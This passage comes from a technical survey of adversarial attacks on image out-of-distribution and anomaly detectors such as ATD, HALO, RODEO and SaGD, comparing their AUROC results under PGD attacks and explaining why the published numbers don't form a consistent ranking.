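| CLIP with class names | 94.7% | below 10% |

CLIP is a vision-language model that measures how well an image matches text. Fort's formula takes the image's highest match score among the inlier class names and subtracts its highest match score among the outlier class names. Inliers therefore score higher, so the sign has to be reversed to fit the convention used here. The method needs no training on either dataset, but it requires knowing the outlier classes in advance.

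A full PGD attack might have degraded detection more at the same budget. With steps of 0.0003, the perturbation reaches 1/255 after about 13 steps. Fort's measurement stops there, while PGD would keep searching for a stronger perturbation within the budget.

However, much of the drop came from attacking enlarged images. The transformer takes 384-by-384-pixel images, and the figures in the table come from attacks on images already enlarged to that size. When Fort attacked the original 32-by-32 images, using 32 outliers, the AUROC at 1/255 was 93.1% for the Mahalanobis distance and 90.1% for the relative version. An attacker who can only submit a CIFAR-sized image would therefore need a larger perturbation to lower the AUROC as much.

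Fort recommended the relative distance, which led by 30 points on enlarged images but trailed by 3 on small ones. Its lead on enlarged images was smaller, 43.2% to 34.5%, when the outliers were SVHN house numbers. He also recommended averaging the scores of two networks. At an input size of 224 by 224, this raised the attacked AUROC of the relative distance from about 69% for each network alone to 78.6%. Fort reports the remaining loss as 9.05 points, but his figures of 97.69% and 78.64% differ by 19.05 points.

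Later tests on CLIP-based detectors used stronger attacks. In the RODEO paper, Mirzaei and colleagues attacked both inliers and outliers at 8/255, with 1,000 steps from each of ten random starts. PLP, which adapts CLIP, fell from 98.4% to 0.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 93.7% to 0.0% on CIFAR-100. EXOE, which also builds on CLIP, fell from 99.6% to 0.3% when each CIFAR-10 class in turn served as the inliers. CLIP's training on 400 million examples evidently gave these detectors no protection.

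### The 2022 re-test of defended detectors

By 2022, several groups had published detectors that they described as robust. Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested these alongside undefended detectors, using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as inliers and averaging the results over eight outlier sets: MNIST, TinyImageNet, Places365, LSUN, iSUN, Birds, Flowers and COIL-100. The attack targeted the detection score with ε = 8/255, one random start and a step size of 2.5ε/N, where N is the number of steps. They used 100 steps against their own detector, ATD, and 10 against the others. The other defended detectors had all been trained at the same ε.

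Most of the networks can work with several detection scores. The table gives one score for each network.

| Detector and score | CIFAR-10: clean | Inliers attacked | Outliers attacked | Both | CIFAR-100: clean | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis | 99.5% | 13.6% | 49.5% | 0.0% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| OpenGAN, features | 97.1% | 47.3% | 42.5% | 26.6% | 95.8% | 8.8% |
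| Adversarial training, Mahalanobis | 77.1% | 42.9% | 52.7% | 23.2% | 64.9% | 10.8% |
| HAT, OpenMax | 82.1% | 61.3% | 64.8% | 41.5% | 70.3% | 26.3% |
| OSAD, OpenMax | 82.7% | 54.4% | 55.4% | 25.1% | 64.7% | 12.3% |
| ALOE, largest probability | 84.3% | 66.4% | 53.8% | 28.7% | 70.1% | 12.7% |
| ATD | 94.3% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 69.3% | 87.7% | 55.3% |

Only ATD stayed above 50% when both groups were attacked. The other methods faced an attack with fewer steps, which could only have helped them, so the difference can't explain ATD's lead. The best earlier method on CIFAR-10 was HAT, which trains without outliers. It outperformed ALOE and OSAD, which were designed for this task.

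Halving the attack budget to 4/255 helped the defended detectors far more than the undefended one. With both groups attacked on CIFAR-10, ATD rose to 88.3% and OSAD to 53.5%, while the undefended vision transformer reached 0.4%.

The re-test also gives little support to Fort's preference for the relative Mahalanobis distance. Averaged over six networks on CIFAR-10, the relative distance's two-sided AUROC was 10.9%, compared with 19.6% for the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

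### Training on attacked outliers

ALOE extends adversarial training from inliers to sample outliers. For an inlier x of class y and a sample outlier x′, it minimizes

max_δ CE(f(x + δ), y) + 0.5 · max_δ CE(f(x′ + δ), uniform),

where CE is the cross-entropy, f(x) is the list of class probabilities and "uniform" gives every class the same probability. The first term teaches the network to classify attacked inliers correctly, and the second teaches it to stay undecided about attacked outliers.

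Chen and colleagues measured what each part of ALOE adds on CIFAR-10, attacking both inliers and outliers with 10 steps at 1/255. Training on attacked inliers alone gave an AUROC of 66.7%. Adding clean outlier examples, a variant they call AOE, raised it to 78.4%. ALOE, which also attacks those outliers during training, raised it to 91.3%.

The last of these gains disappeared at 8/255. In the 2022 re-test, AOE and ALOE had two-sided AUROCs of 28.5% and 28.7% when both used the largest class probability. The training outliers may matter here as well as the budget. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from 80 million varied web images, whereas Azizmalayeri and colleagues name a collection of food photographs.

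ALOE did much better on traffic signs than on CIFAR-100. An attack at 1/255 lowered its AUROC from 99.8% to 99.0% with German road signs as inliers, and from 83.7% to 61.2% on CIFAR-100.

### Generating the outliers

A fixed collection of sample outliers covers only some of the things a detector might meet. ATD supplements it with a generator, a network that learns to produce outliers the detector mistakes for inliers. The generator makes lists of features instead of images, because features have fewer dimensions and are easier to imitate. A network trained with HAT extracts the same kind of features from real images, and a discriminator D then estimates how likely each list is to come from an inlier. D maximizes

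E_in[log min_δ D(h(x + δ))] + ½ E_out[log(1 − max_δ D(h(x′ + δ)))] + ½ E_z[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

where h is the feature extractor and G(z) is the generator's output for random input z. The generator tries to make the same quantity small. Training attacks the real inliers and real outliers but leaves the generated features alone, since the generator already designs them to fool D.

Most of ATD's robustness depends on the feature extractor. With features from an ordinary network, its two-sided AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 2.9%. HAT features raised this to 51.1% even when the discriminator was trained without attacks, and training it with attacks raised the figure to 69.3%.

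RODEO generates whole images and is designed to keep these outliers close to the inliers. Mirzaei and colleagues explain why with a simple model. Inliers have mean 0 and real outliers have mean 4, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker can move any input by 1. The best boundary a detector can learn lies halfway between the inliers and its *training* outliers. If the training outliers also have mean 4, the boundary is at 2, and the attacker causes false alarms on 16% of inliers and misses on 16% of real outliers. If they have mean 6, the boundary moves to 3. False alarms then fall to 2%, but the detector misses half of the real outliers under attack.

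To make near outliers, RODEO works as follows:

1. It finds words close to the inlier's label, such as "nail" for "screw", and adds negative descriptions such as "broken screw".
2. It adds noise to an inlier image, then removes the noise with a diffusion model while CLIP steers the result towards one of those words.
3. It discards generated images that still match the inlier label too well.
4. It trains a classifier on attacked inliers and attacked generated images, with one extra class for the latter.

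An attack on both groups, with 1,000 steps from ten starts at 8/255, lowered RODEO's AUROC from 93.2% to 69.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 88.1% to 64.7% on CIFAR-100. ATD scored 69.1% and 54.8% under the same attack. Generating images therefore gave almost no advantage on CIFAR-10 but an advantage of about 10 points on CIFAR-100.

A comparison of training outliers suggests when the extra work is worthwhile. Each test used one class as the inliers and applied the same attack to both inliers and outliers, with a perturbation limit of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and MNIST and 2/255 for the brain scans.

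| Training outliers | CIFAR-10: clean | Attacked | MNIST: clean | Attacked | Head CT: clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 64.4% | 15.2% | 60.1% | 11.6% | 59.0% | 0.5% |
| ImageNet photographs | 87.3% | 69.3% | 90.0% | 42.8% | 61.8% | 1.3% |
| RODEO's generated images | 87.4% | 70.2% | 99.4% | 94.6% | 87.3% | 68.6% |

For CIFAR-10, ImageNet photographs work about as well as generated images because the photographs already resemble the inliers. Few photographs resemble a handwritten digit or a CT scan, so generated images make a large difference for those kinds of data.

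### Joint losses

HALO builds on TRADES, a form of adversarial training that separates two aims. One is to answer correctly on the clean image, and the other is to give nearly the same answer on the attacked image. Lyons Keenan and colleagues apply this split to both groups:

inlier loss = CE(f(x), y) + 3 · max_δ KL(f(x), f(x + δ)) + 0.5 · CE(f(x + 2δ), y_h)

outlier loss = KL(f(x′), uniform) + 3 · max_δ KL(f(x′), f(x′ + δ)).

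KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The outlier loss has a weight of two in the total. The last term of the inlier loss comes from HAT. It doubles the perturbation and trains the network to output y_h, the label that an ordinary network gives to x + δ. This discourages the network from giving the same answer far beyond the perturbation budget, because doing so would reduce accuracy on clean images.

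Lyons Keenan and colleagues compared HALO with earlier methods on CIFAR-10 under 40-step attacks at 8/255. The table gives their results averaged over six outlier sets, and the last column leaves out MNIST.

| Detector | Clean | Inliers attacked | Outliers attacked | Both | Both, without MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | 96.6% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TRADES | 72.0% | 57.6% | 60.5% | 46.1% | 48.6% |
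| ALOE | 76.5% | 53.1% | 59.0% | 35.9% | 34.9% |
| OSAD | 79.1% | 57.2% | 62.2% | 39.6% | 39.3% |
| ATD | 88.0% | 66.1% | 72.3% | 48.9% | 39.6% |
| HALO | 91.1% | 77.8% | 79.6% | 61.8% | 58.8% |

HALO has the best score in every column that reports results under attack. Most of its gain over classifier training comes from the outlier loss. In a separate comparison over three runs, HAT alone had a two-sided AUROC of 43.7%, HALO without the HAT term reached 58.8%, and full HALO reached 60.4%.

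ATD's second place under two-sided attack depends on its score of 95.5% on MNIST. On the other five datasets, it did worse than TRADES, which trains without outliers. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suspect that ATD's unstable training left its detector overfitted to MNIST, a fairly simple dataset.

### Flatter loss surfaces

Adversarial training can produce a loss that changes sharply with small changes in the network's weights, which makes training unstable. SaGD counters this with sharpness-aware minimization. Before each update, the method moves the weights θ a short distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss L fastest, and it computes the update there:

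θ* = θ + ρ · ∇L(θ)/‖∇L(θ)‖, then θ ← θ − η · ∇L(θ*),

where η is the learning rate. This steers training towards regions where the loss stays low nearby. SaGD uses a version adapted to curved spaces, because it places image features on a sphere and in a hyperbolic space. It trains on attacked inliers and needs no sample outliers.

Li and colleagues report that 10 steps of PGD at 8/255 lowered SaGD's AUROC on CIFAR-10 only from 95.8% to 94.7%, averaged over six outlier sets. Without the flattening step, AUROC under PGD was also 94.7%, although FPR95 was about two points worse, so that step can't account for the small drop in AUROC.

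Li and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results suggest that the attacks targeted the wrong quantity. SaGD's AUROC was higher under PGD than on clean images, at 88.1% against 87.3%, and ATD's was 82.9% both on clean images and under FAB. The attacks came from the Torchattacks library, whose standard versions try to change a classifier's answer rather than a nearest-neighbour distance like SaGD's. An attack on that distance could give a far lower AUROC, so SaGD's 94.7% is weak evidence of how it compares with HALO or RODEO.

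### Harder and easier inliers

Detectors that did well on CIFAR-10 have done worse on datasets with more varied images. Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested HALO with CIFAR-100 as inliers and five outlier sets, using the same 40-step attack at 8/255. Its average AUROC was 77.2% on clean images. It fell to 52.0% when only the inliers or only the outliers were attacked, and to 30% when both were. TRADES also scored 30% when both were attacked, so HALO's additional training on outliers brought no benefit in that test.

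The number of classes explains only part of the decline. Lyons Keenan and colleagues retrained HALO on the first 25 classes of CIFAR-100 and tested it with CIFAR-10 images as outliers. The two-sided AUROC was 30.7%, compared with 24.1% with all 100 classes. They suggest that the size of the dataset or the variety of its images matters more.

On TinyImageNet, HALO's two-sided AUROC averaged 38% over five outlier sets at a budget of only 2/255. OSAD did slightly better, at 43%.

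Road signs again proved much easier. With texture photographs as outliers, and both inliers and outliers attacked at 8/255 for 40 steps, HALO fell from 99.8% to 94.3%, ATD from 97.9% to 81.0% and ALOE from 91.5% to 53.9%. Signs have standard shapes and colours, which probably leaves a wider gap between inliers and outliers. Textures also look very different from road signs, so the result doesn't show how HALO would handle an unfamiliar sign.

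### Industrial inspection

Defect detection is a different problem because a scratched part looks almost the same as a sound one. Mirzaei and colleagues tested nine detectors on MVTecAD, attacking images of both sound and defective parts with perturbations of up to 2/255, using 1,000 steps from each of ten starts. The table shows results for six of the detectors.

| Detector | Clean | Both attacked |
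|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 99.6% | 6.5% |
| Transformaly | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| EXOE | 76.2% | 0.2% |
| PrincipaLS | 63.8% | 24.0% |
| APAE | 62.1% | 3.9% |
| RODEO | 61.5% | 14.9% |

PatchCore, which compares each patch of a photograph with patches from photographs of defect-free parts, is nearly perfect on clean images but does far worse than chance under attack. PrincipaLS and APAE, which were designed to resist attacks, also fail under attack, and neither works well on clean images.

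RODEO's approach doesn't transfer to this task. In the same paper, training on outliers generated by an older method, GOE, worked better than training on RODEO's, giving an AUROC of 18.0% under attack. Training on ImageNet photographs gave 0.0%, presumably because a detector that learns to distinguish screws from landscapes doesn't learn anything about scratches.

COBRA, designed for industrial inspection, kept 75.1% on MVTecAD and 73.8% on VisA under attacks with the same budget and the same number of steps and restarts. Its MVTecAD score is 60 points higher than RODEO's, and the two papers share a first author, so their testing practices are less likely to differ. The few-shot detector from the previous section isn't comparable, because its evaluators used a larger budget and attacked it through a substitute network.

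### Why the published numbers don't form a ranking

Three detectors appear in several of these papers, so we can see how much results for the same method vary. All figures below are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Test | Attack | ATOM | ALOE | ATD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azizmalayeri and colleagues | both groups, 10 steps for ALOE and 100 for the others | 6.7% | 28.7% | 69.3% |
| Mirzaei and colleagues | both groups, 1,000 steps, ten starts | 24.4% | 5.0% | 69.1% |
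| Lyons Keenan and colleagues | both groups, 40 steps | 0.5% | 35.9% | 48.9% |
| Li and colleagues | Torchattacks PGD, 10 steps | 72.6% | not tested | 79.6% |

HALO scored 13 points higher than ATD when Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested them side by side. Comparing ATD's 79.6% in the last row with the 61.8% in HALO's own paper would instead suggest that ATD is much better.

Some of the disagreement may be a clerical error, with the names ATOM and ALOE swapped in the RODEO paper's CIFAR-10 results. The clean AUROCs in that paper are 82.7% for ATOM and 97.8% for ALOE, but in the 2022 re-test they were 98.3% for ATOM and 84.3% for ALOE. The figures under attack are reversed in the same way, while the CIFAR-100 figures are in the expected order.

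Training data explains part of the spread in ATD's results. Its developers used a feature extractor trained on about 500,000 extra web images labelled by another classifier. Lyons Keenan and colleagues considered this unfair to the other methods and retrained ATD without the extra images. When they gave the images to both detectors, ATD's two-sided AUROC rose from 48.9% to 59.1%, while HALO's was 60.8%. This reduced HALO's lead from 13 points to less than two, although HALO was still seven points ahead with MNIST left out.

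The gap is even wider on other inlier datasets. On CIFAR-100, ATD's two-sided AUROC was 55.3% in its developers' test but averaged 28% in the HALO paper. On TinyImageNet, its developers reported 63.5% at an attack budget of 4/255, while the HALO team measured about 29% at half that budget. The two papers used different outlier sets and training, and the HALO team also shrank the TinyImageNet images to 32 by 32 pixels, so the figures don't show which difference contributes most to the gap.

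Agreement between papers can also be weaker evidence when they share authors. ATD's 69.3% and 69.1% match closely, but the ATD and RODEO papers share three authors (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and Rohban), and COBRA comes from an overlapping group. The HALO paper, from the University of Melbourne, provides the most useful outside test of ATD, ALOE, OSAD and ATOM because it attacks the detection scores and retrains the models under similar conditions, although its authors were promoting a competing method. None of these re-tests covers RODEO, HALO, SaGD or COBRA, whose results here all come from their own developers.
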